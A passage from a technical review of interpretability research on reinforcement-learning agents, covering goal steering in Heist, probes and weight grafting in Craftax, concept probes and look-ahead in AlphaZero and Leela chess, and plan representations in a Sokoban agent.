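The probe's 99.3% score also doesn't show that conv3a contains a goal. In ordinary play, the target is always the first object in the fixed order that the agent hasn't yet collected, so a probe trained on ordinary play could score well by detecting whether the blue key is still in the maze. That information is already in the image, and without a baseline that probes the image directly, it is unclear how much the network's processing adds. Running the probe on episodes where the agent passes over a blue key and heads for the green one could separate the blue key's presence from its role as the target. The steering experiments produce many such episodes.

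### Adding one number to a whole layer

For these experiments, the author built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, and varied which object lay where. The edit, which the author calls offset steering, adds the same number c to every activation in a layer:

h' = h + c · (1, 1, …, 1)

At conv4a, an offset of +4.8 made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time. The red key was harder to select. The agent took it first at most 52% of the time, at an offset of −5.8. No offset in that layer made the agent reach the gem first more than about 3% of the time. At the most extreme offsets the agent more often collected nothing, but otherwise it could still navigate. Vectors like the cheese vector were much less effective.

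A uniform offset contains no information about where the green key is, and the objects changed places between trials, so the edit must affect which visible object the agent heads for. This goes further than the edits to channel 55 in the maze network, which may only have changed where the cheese appeared to be.

It still isn't clear whether the offset changes the agent's choice of key or just stops the network from registering the blue one. In the second case, the agent would also go for the green key, because that is the next object in its usual order. The author's explanation is close to this second possibility. It says that positive offsets imitate the activations of a later stage of the game, when the agent has already collected something. Deleting the blue key from the picture and comparing the agent's behaviour with that of the steered agent would show how much of the steering effect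 this explanation accounts for.

If positive offsets imitate later stages, larger ones should steer the agent to the red key and then the gem. This roughly happened at conv2a, where the red key reached 75% at +0.30 and the gem reached 12.2% at +0.40. At conv4a, however, the red key required a negative offset. The author is unsure why and suggests that the signal may wrap around. The gem was easiest to select at conv1a, where it reached 50%, even though the probe for the current target failed at that layer.

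The author found the effective offsets by trying many values and acknowledges that it is hard to predict which offset will select which object. A layer-wide shift can therefore redirect the agent, but the author has not shown that anyone can read off the current target and predict what a given shift will do. A useful control would add c to a random half of the activations and subtract it from the other half. This vector has the same length as the uniform offset, so if it redirected the agent equally well, the effect would not depend on the overall level of activation.

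### Negative values and places still to visit

The author then followed the channels over whole episodes. In the channels that varied most, the mean activation jumped whenever the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of conv4a, it rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go, and the values around an object rose to nearly zero once the agent had taken it. The author calls this spatial gating. The agent doesn't need memory to do this, because a collected object disappears from the picture.

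The summary gives two accounts of the negative values, one in which they mark places worth visiting and another in which they suppress future targets until their turn comes. Setting the values in a region to zero should make the agent less likely to go there under the first account and more likely under the second.

This test clamped activations to zero in three arms of the cross maze, including the one with the blue key. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked its way into the others. When the objects were shuffled, the agent avoided the clamped arms whatever they contained. Removing channels from the edit one at a time left a set of 13, out of 32, that still produced the full effect. Dropping a single channel from that set could lower the success rate by as much as 25%. These results favour the view that the values mark places to visit.

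Clamping is also better evidence than the large offsets, because zero lies within the normal range of these activations. But clamping removes everything the edited channels contain about an arm, including any sign that an object is there. An agent that sees only one object will go to it, whether or not the network marks targets with negative values. A stronger test would restore the negative values around the spot where the agent has already collected an object, and check whether the agent returns there.

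In some edits, the author set one channel at one position to a chosen value. This could redirect the agent towards a particular object, and different ranges of values worked for different objects. Most of the successful values were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of the network's normal activations, so the author treats the results as evidence about the structure of the learned weights, not about how the agent ordinarily operates.

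These results come from one game and one small network, mostly from a single checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training). The gating pattern also appeared at other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels changed, so channel 18 may have a different role in a network trained for slightly longer.

### Predicting the next achievement in Craftax

Heist has four possible targets, all visible at once. Craftax has many more, and the player sees only the nearby part of the world. It is a two-dimensional survival game with nine floors, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights 19 kinds of creature (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024). Each of its 65 achievements gives between 1 and 8 points of reward, but only the first time the player completes it in an episode. Many achievements depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table,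 which requires wood.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up from the research programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), tried to find and change the goals of an agent in Craftax. Wentworth's 2022 proposal, "retargeting the search", inspired the work. It suggests that if an agent has a general ability to work out how to reach a goal, one might replace the goal and leave the ability intact. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. It worked from a buffer of past observations, so unlike the Heist network it could keep track of a goal from one step to the next.

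The author trained linear probes to predict four things from the agent's activations:

- the next achievement that will earn a reward
- the next type of item the agent will gather
- the next item it will craft
- the next visible square with which it will interact

The probes were accurate, but baselines trained on the raw observations were equally accurate. When the author used the probes' weights as steering vectors, the agent did not pursue the corresponding goals. The author inferred from the equal scores that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation, and that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

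### What the equal scores leave open

Equal scores do not show that the agent has no goals. The baseline did well because the situation usually makes the next step obvious. For example, an agent with a stone pickaxe and iron in view will probably mine the iron. Even if the agent represents "get iron" as its goal then, an observer can guess that goal from the scene. We would therefore expect equal scores from an agent whose goals follow predictably from its surroundings, as well as from an agent with no goals.

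In Heist, as in Craftax, the picture determines the agent's next target in ordinary play, so a good enough model of the pixels would predict the target as well as any probe of the activations. But shifting the activations can send the agent to a different key. A test that rules out a target representation because a pixel model matches the probe would therefore be wrong about Heist, so it isn't sound in Craftax either.

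The form of the input also affects the comparison. The Craftax agent receives the symbolic version of the game, which according to Matthews and colleagues consists of 8,268 numbers that list the type of every block and creature in view, along with the player's inventory, health and other attributes. A linear probe can use these numbers directly, but extracting the same facts from pixels, as in Heist, would be much harder. An agent trained on images could therefore beat its baseline just by recognising objects, while an agent trained on the symbolic version could have an equally rich representation of its goal and only match its baseline.

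Experiments on Crafter, the simpler game that Craftax extends, show that a probe's score can change a lot while the underlying information stays the same. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe to predict which of 22 achievements would come next. The probe was right 44.9% of the time with an ordinary agent, and 73.6% with an agent whose training also made its activations resemble those associated with the next achievement. The probed part of the network receives only the current image, so the extra training made information already in the image easier for a linear probe to read. The second agent also played the game better, although its training differed in other ways too.

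Moon and colleagues took their labels from episodes played by an expert policy, so their probe measured how well the activations predict what an expert would do next, which may not be what the agent itself would do. The Craftax labels come from the agent's own future, but they may still not match its goal. An agent looking for iron may defeat a zombie on the way. The whole approach will then be labeled with the zombie, and a probe that correctly identifies iron as the goal will be marked wrong.

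A fairer comparison would leave out the moments when the scene makes the next achievement obvious. Because this agent has a buffer, researchers could also compare moments with identical observations but different pasts, such as when the agent has just turned away from a cave and when it has just turned away from a lake.

The failed steering is separate evidence against the idea that the probe directions control the agent's goals. But if the goal can be inferred from the scene, a probe trained to detect "get wood" may instead find the direction for "tree in view, no wood in the inventory". Steering also depends on the strength of the edit, as Taufeeque and colleagues found in Sokoban. The Craftax author limits the negative conclusion about control to the technique used, and the steering result doesn't support a broader one.

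### Grafting weights

The author had more success changing the agent's weights. The author first fine-tuned the agent (trained it further) separately on 12 different rewards, for 50 million steps each time, with a penalty for large changes to the weights. The rewards included ones for killing cows, making torches, gathering coal and placing stone on water. The author then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent, which is called grafting, and measured the reward it earned over 1,000 episodes.

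Grafting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million fine-tuned weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent was enough for it to do as well on the new reward as the fully fine-tuned agent. Five fine-tuning runs for one reward, each with a different random seed, produced sets of most-changed weights that had a substantial fraction in common. Five random sets of 25,000 weights would be expected to share none. Fine-tuning for rewards that call for similar skills, such as killing zombies and killing skeletons, changed many of the same weights. Grafting the weights for two rewards at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

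This is strong evidence that small changes to particular weights can alter what the agent pursues, but much weaker evidence that the original agent stored its goals in those weights. The penalty discouraged changes during fine-tuning, so the small number of changed weights is partly a product of the method. The grafted values also came from another 50 million steps of learning, not from the original agent.

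The author considers two explanations. The weights may evaluate how well an action serves a goal, so that grafting makes one goal count for more. Or they may strengthen a reflex, such as mining coal whenever it is nearby. The author leans towards reflexes and finds no sign of long-term planning, but calls the results inconclusive on whether the agent contains editable goal information. Success at gathering iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, does not show that the agent plans ahead, because the original agent had already learned to make pickaxes for their own reward.

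All 12 rewards were for things the agent had some reason to do in its original training. A harder test would reward something it had no reason to do, such as returning to its starting point. A small graft might be enough here too if the agent had a general mechanism for reaching goals, with a replaceable target, but if it had only a collection of reflexes, the new behaviour should need many more weights or more training.

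### Goals in weights, activations and the scene

An agent's goal can depend on its weights, its activations and the scene together. In Heist, the habit of taking the blue key first is in the weights, since nothing else persists from one episode to the next. The scene shows which keys remain. At each step, the network uses its weights and the scene to compute activations that influence where the agent goes, and it discards them before the next step. If those activations represent a target, the network works it out again from the scene at every step and doesn't need to remember it.

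In Craftax, the grafts show that changing the weights changes what the agent pursues, but not whether the network computes a current target. To test this, researchers could give the original agent and the grafted, cow-hunting agent the same observations, take the average difference between their activations at some layer, and add it to the original agent's activations. If the original agent then hunted cows, the graft would be working through something in the activations. If it didn't hunt cows at any layer or strength tested, that would support the explanation that the agent relies on many separate reflexes.

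Researchers can hide the goal so that the scene doesn't reveal it. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks without rewards to predict the actions of expert agents that visit coloured locations in a particular order. The input didn't state the order, so the networks had to infer the current subgoal from what the expert had done so far. A linear probe on a gridworld model assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the steps went by, as expected if the model was accumulating evidence from the past.

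To steer the models, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a matrix U for each subgoal, with the model's own weights frozen, and applied it to the activations h:

h' = h + U·h

Unlike a fixed steering vector, this edit depends on the current activations. Switching from one matrix to the next made the models complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that had not occurred in training. The edits worked best near the middle of the network, although the probe could read the subgoal from the middle through to the last layer. A direction that is good for reading a goal may therefore come too late in the network to change it. The matrices were trained on examples of the desired behaviour, so their success is stronger evidence that the later layers can be driven towards a subgoal than of how the model selects one unaided. Nobody has reported trying such edits on the Craftax agent, where the probe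 directions failed.

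## Chess networks, human concepts and future moves

In Heist and Craftax, researchers tried to find out which goal an agent was pursuing. In chess the goal never changes, so researchers instead study what a network computes about a position and whether it works out moves beyond the next one. Most of this work concerns DeepMind's AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design.

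### One pass and the search around it

Each system has two parts. The first is a neural network that takes in a position and produces, in a single pass, a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. The second is Monte Carlo tree search, which runs the network many times before each move. Each time, the search follows a promising line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. The search tries moves that look good more often, and the engine usually plays the move it tried most.

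AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns by playing against itself. For *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained several copies for a million steps each, using 800 search simulations per move, according to their 2021 preprint. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to each move's share of the search visits, and its estimate of the outcome gets closer to the game's actual result. If the search spends 600 of 800 visits on one knight move, the target probability for that move is 0.75.

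The network therefore learns to predict in one pass the result the search reaches after examining hundreds of continuations. This training rewards internal computation that anticipates later moves, but it equally rewards rules of thumb that give the same result.

Like the maze and Heist networks, these networks have no hidden state. AlphaZero's input contains the current position and the seven before it, but the network must recompute any later move after the opponent replies.

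### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learns chess without human games, so its network need not compute anything a human player would recognise. McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probes to find out whether it does. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The team wrote another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

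The positions came from 100,000 human games. For concepts with a continuous value c, the team chose the probe's weights to minimise

average of (w · h + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where h holds the 16,384 activations of one layer. The second term penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on relatively few activations. The score is r², the share of the variation in c that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

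The team trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in training. Probes on the raw input and on the untrained network served as baselines. Both scored low for many concepts, so training had made the information easier to read. Training can't have added information, because the input already shows the whole board.

After 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. An opponent's threat of checkmate in one move became easier to decode from layer to layer. Stockfish's measure of threats was easiest to decode in an early layer and much harder in later ones, perhaps because later layers use this information and then discard it. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, scored low everywhere. The penalty on weights may partly explain this, because a feature that can occur anywhere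 on the board may require weights for many squares.

Many scores stayed low for about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. The team also used a handful of concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of the outcome at each stage of training. Material, the number and worth of the pieces, became important first. King safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. The network came to favour standard opening moves between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Kramnik, who had not yet seen these results, compared games between successive versions and noticed a similar order. In his view, the version at 32,000 steps had a much better grasp of material than the one at 16,000, and later versions were better at judging attacks on the king.

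Probes could detect the concepts from about the time the network's play changed, as we would expect if the network used them. But McGrath and colleagues did not edit the activations, and they acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation. A probe for king safety may be detecting something else that usually accompanies a safe king.

They also found hints of look-ahead. A threat of checkmate depends on what the opponent could do next. The team also examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation. In 12 of these positions the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula leaves such captures to its search, whereas AlphaZero's activations seem to reflect them in advance. But this is weak evidence of calculation, because a network could learn to recognise an exposed queen or a mate in one without representing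 any sequence of moves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes for known concepts cannot reveal unknown ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack. They compared the line of play that the search chose from a position with worse lines that it had rejected. They ran the network on the positions along each line, and looked for the vector v with the smallest total weight such that, at every depth t,

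v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. A vector of zeros satisfies the inequality trivially, so it has to be excluded. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

A vector can meet these conditions without representing a new idea. For example, one that only tracked who was winning would tend to score higher along the chosen line in any position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the candidates, first by whether another network could learn from them. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned faster from concept positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage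 eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with human games. For each set of games, the team tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions in the network's activations. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. A vector that passes this filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it is not necessarily new to humans.

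Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts and fell on 2.

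In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the defence of Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Grandmasters know each of these ideas separately, but Schut and colleagues consider the combination new.

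The results suggest that the grandmasters learned something, but not necessarily the concepts. Schut and colleagues note that the lesson may have prompted the grandmasters to look for more counterintuitive moves in general, though they think top players are less susceptible to this. The grandmasters had no comparison group like the one for the network students, which trained on random positions. Showing other players equally surprising AlphaZero moves that do not share a concept would help distinguish the two explanations.

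There is some evidence that AlphaZero itself uses vectors of this kind. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues steered the network with vectors for strategic themes that humans had already labelled:

h' = (1 − α)h + αβ(|h| / |v|)v

The constants α and β set the strength of the edit. The edit improved AlphaZero's choices in puzzles on the matching theme, and it helped more when the vector identified its theme more accurately on held-out positions. The test used familiar themes, so it does not show whether the newly discovered vectors influence play in the same way.

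### A move two turns ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied whether Leela's network represents its own later moves. They used a version trained on the searches of an earlier model and ran it without search. A slightly smaller network, also playing without search, reached a Lichess rating above 2600, far higher than most amateurs' ratings.

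Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the third move is Leela's second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. The target squares of the first and third moves are g6 and h4.

Many positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues filtered a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. They kept the remaining puzzles only if Leela gave every one of these moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly predictable, which left about 22,500. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the target square of the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

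Leela is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so a technique called activation patching can be applied to one square at a time. For each puzzle, the team made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that made Leela much less likely to choose the winning move but barely affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations on one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct first move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move.

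The square where the two positions differ had the largest effect in early layers, and the target square of the first move had the largest effect in late layers, neither of which is surprising. In the middle of the network, the target square of the third move also had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

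Information from h4 must reach g6 to affect the first move. In a transformer, attention heads move information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square receives from every other. In the head L12H12, the team zeroed the single weight that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights.

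Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves. A "knight head", for example, connects squares a knight's move apart. The team took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's target square, except along the link representing the move itself. In 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use these heads to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

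Finally, the team trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It gives each square y the score

score of y = (U h_y) · (V h_first)

plus a constant, where h_first holds the activations on the first move's target square, and U and V are trained matrices. The probe picked the right square in 92% of held-out puzzles, using activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela managed 15%. The 92% applies to difficult puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it says little about how often Leela represents later moves in ordinary games.

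### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied widely. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and the probe for that move did only slightly better than on an untrained network.

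Cruz also sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move and the third move went elsewhere, as in many sacrifices. When all three moves went to different squares, no head stood out. L12H12 also mattered more in lines ending in checkmate. Jenner and colleagues had already found weaker effects in puzzles where the first two moves had different target squares, so the mechanism they identified is partly specialised.

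Their experiments followed only one line of play at a time. To test whether Leela represents alternatives, Cruz selected about 600 puzzles in which its policy was split between two first moves, each leading to a different third move. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, so later moves in both lines seem to influence the choice. This is a limited form of comparison, covering far fewer possibilities than the tree that the external search examines.

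### Correct moves that the last layers override

Leela may not play the winning continuation even when it represents it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each layer's activations through the network's final output stage to see which move ranked highest at that layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the correct move ranked highest at some earlier layer but the full network chose another.

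An early layer might find the right move by luck, so they repeated the look-ahead experiments on these "forgotten" puzzles. The results were similar but somewhat weaker. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In these cases, information about the later move is present and raises the probability of the right first move, but not by enough for Leela to play it.

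Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers bias Leela toward safe play. They estimated the direction in the activations that most increases Leela's preference for moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then shifted the second-to-last layer's activations in the opposite direction. This edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger effect than random vectors had.

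This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that the edit works by letting the network play a solution it had already found, because the edited network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before the edit. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices or attacks, so making Leela favor riskier moves should help with many of them, whether or not it had already found the answer.

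When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training signal does not favor these mistakes. The preference for safe moves probably suits most positions in Leela's training games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

A network could mark h4 as important without calculating that a rook will move there after a pawn captures on g6. It might have learned that knight sacrifices near a cornered king often occur alongside a rook on the edge of the board. A probe could then decode the third move, and patching the activations at its square would affect the first move, even though the network had not calculated the sequence step by step.

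Jenner and colleagues answer that their three kinds of evidence together point to look-ahead in many complex positions. They do not claim that Leela always uses it, and they say they do not know the exact algorithm. Their choice of puzzles rules out patterns simple enough for the smaller network, but that network has only 390,000 parameters and Leela has 109 million, so Leela could be using much subtler patterns.

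The experiment on piece-movement heads is harder to explain by memorised patterns, because those heads apply general facts about how pieces move to a piece that is not yet on the square. Cruz's finding that L12H12 responds to similar arrangements of target squares at different depths also suggests a reusable procedure. But a step-by-step calculation should include the opponent's reply, yet patching the reply's target square has little effect when that square is distinct from the others. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz could decode the replies from the activations, so the network may use them in a way that patching misses. Cruz concludes that the evidence is not yet enough to distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

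Patching mainly shows that disrupting activations at the third move's square weakens Leela's original choice of first move. A more direct test would make the network represent a different third move, leave the rest of the position unchanged, and check whether Leela switches to the first move that prepares it. Such a switch would be much better evidence that the later move guides the earlier one.

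Whatever mechanism Leela uses, it starts afresh with every position. Jenner and colleagues retrained the network to work without past positions, so their version takes only the current board as input. After the opponent captures on g6, the network has to compute the rook move again, whereas a recurrent agent, such as the one that plays Sokoban, could keep its plan in its hidden state.

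## Reading and altering the plan of a Sokoban agent

In the version of Sokoban most often used to test agents, the playable board is 8 by 8 squares and holds four boxes, four targets and some walls. The player moves one square at a time and must push every box onto a target. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once.

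Because the player can't pull boxes, some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can never leave it, and a box against the outer wall can only slide along it. Even putting a box on a target can make a level unsolvable. If one target is at the mouth of a corridor and another is at the far end, putting a box on the first can block the player from the corridor for good. The rewards encourage this mistake. The agent gets 1 point for each box it puts on a target and another 10 for finishing the level, and loses a small amount for every step. A hasty push can therefore earn a point immediately but forfeit the 10 points for finishing.

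### An agent that benefits from waiting

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a model-free agent, one trained without an explicit model of how the game responds to its moves, could do well at puzzles that seem to require planning. They used a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps and overwrites in its hidden state. A ConvLSTM arranges that hidden state in channels, each a grid with one position per board square, and updates it with convolutional filters.

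The most studied version has three of these layers and runs all three in sequence three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick. At every tick, each layer receives the picture of the board, and the bottom layer also receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. The filters pass information only between nearby squares, but averages and maxima taken over the whole board carry information across it faster. The design includes neither the rules of Sokoban nor a search procedure.

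After a billion steps of training, this agent solved 99% of test levels from the easiest of three sets. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and an agent designed to simulate future steps solved 84%. Guez and colleagues made the medium and hard sets by filtering out levels that trained agents could solve.

They also gave the agent thinking steps at the start of a level, during which it stood still while the network kept running on the same picture. The agent then solved considerably more levels. Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained their own copy of the network, found that six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. A feedforward network would repeat the same computation at every thinking step, so the improvement must come through the hidden state.

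Guez and colleagues took a behaviourist view of planning and looked for three abilities that a planner should have: generalising to new layouts, learning from little data and making use of extra time. The DRC showed all three, but its behaviour doesn't reveal what the network does with the extra time.

### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues trained probes on a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the easiest set. For each square, some probes predicted the side from which the agent would next enter it. Others predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, or "never" if no box would. The smallest probes had 160 weights and used only one layer's activations at the square being predicted.

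Averaging the F1 scores that they list for each label gives these macro F1 scores:

| What the probe reads | Agent's next entry | Box's next exit |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Observation, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The observation baseline was bound to do badly because its input covers at most a square and its immediate neighbours, while the activations for a square can combine information from the whole board. The gap therefore shows that the network has computed the future moves and stored them at the squares they concern, not that they are missing from the full input. Widening the probe on the activations to a 3×3 patch improved its score only slightly (from 0.93 to 0.95 for boxes in layer 2), which confirms that the information is stored at individual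 squares.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. They trained much larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These beat their baseline only slightly. The plan is more like a map with arrows that mark the routes but not which move comes at which step. When drawn on the board, the decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Most mistakes concerned the player's walking between pushes.

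They then forced the agent to take five thinking steps in each of 1,000 episodes, and decoded the map after each of the 15 ticks. The scores for both labels rose from tick to tick. The observation never changed, so the extra accuracy came from computation that the hidden state carried forward. Part of the rise may have occurred because the probes were trained on activations recorded at the end of ordinary steps, and the hidden state needs a few ticks to settle into a form the probes can decode.

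A behavioural test avoids that problem because it doesn't use probes. Bush and colleagues built levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at its far end. The agent starts next to the first box, and if it pushes that box onto the nearby target, it can never reach the far box. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor had length 2, and three when it had length 14. We would expect this if the network builds a route square by square, because it would then take longer to compute that the far box requires an open entrance. In the examples that Bush and colleagues decoded from the longest corridors, a path grew backwards from the far box, and the planned push at the entrance changed direction once the path arrived there.

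An agent doesn't need memory to represent this kind of map. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on a feedforward network that plays Sokoban, and it predicted the directions of future box moves with an F1 of 84.5%. But the map didn't improve during the episode, because the network had to compute it again from each new picture.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To see whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the unedited agent takes the short one. In 200 levels, these were routes for the player to walk to the part of the board with the boxes. In another 200, they were routes for pushing a box. Each set of 200 came from 25 designs in eight orientations, so its levels are not independent tests.

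The edit had two parts. At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route, until the player or the box had passed it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. The controls used random vectors of similar length, and each figure below averages five trained or five random probes:

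| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. For the agent's route, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some must have worked often and others hardly at all. The random vectors probably succeeded because each level has only two routes, so any vector that makes the short one look unusable sends the agent along the other. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and kept only the direction vectors, success fell much further for the agent's route than for the box's. They infer that the network plans the player's walk largely by avoiding certain squares.

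The box edits in layer 3 are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never produced the same result. In layer 1 the advantage over random vectors was only 25 points. Weak edits changed little, and very strong ones disrupted the agent. In the examples shown, the map decoded four steps into an edited episode followed the long route well beyond the edited squares, so the network had built a new plan around the change.

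A further experiment used 200 levels like the corridor ones, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. The researchers edited only the target square at the corridor's entrance, marking it as a square that the player would later step onto. Although the edit specified nothing about the box beside that square, in layer 2 it was highly successful at making the agent push the box out of the way and solve the level. An edit that acted directly on the output for one move couldn't easily do this, because the changed label and the push that followed concern different squares and objects. The network seems to have combined the false information about the player's route with how a badly placed box would affect that route.

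Marking the box's new direction instead worked no better than random vectors in layer 2, but it worked well in layer 3. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its planned routes in layer 2 or just after it, and that layer 3 only updates the boxes' routes.

The researchers also compared 50 copies of the agent saved early in training. Copies whose maps were easier to read with the probes also gained more from thinking steps. This fits the idea that the agent uses thinking time to improve the map, but most abilities improve during early training, so both measures would probably rise together even if they were unrelated.

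### Single moves on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the hard levels, where greedy play fails. Their probes read 192 activations for each square, drawn from all three layers at once. The box probe had an F1 of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. Fifty steps before a box moved, the box probe predicted the direction of the move correctly at least 90% of the time.

That figure is less extraordinary than it sounds, because nothing on a Sokoban board changes unless the player changes it. A correct route stays correct, so once the network has settled on one, predicting a move 50 steps ahead is no harder than predicting it 5 steps ahead. The result shows that the agent settles on most of its box routes early and keeps to them.

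The edits had much less effect than in the handcrafted levels. In each test, the researchers changed the planned direction at the square where the box or the player stood, then checked whether the next move followed the change. Box edits worked in 49.3% of cases and agent edits in 7.1%. The network tended not to make pushes that would leave a box stuck, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. On this best-case measure, box edits worked in 82.5% of cases and agent edits in 20.7%.

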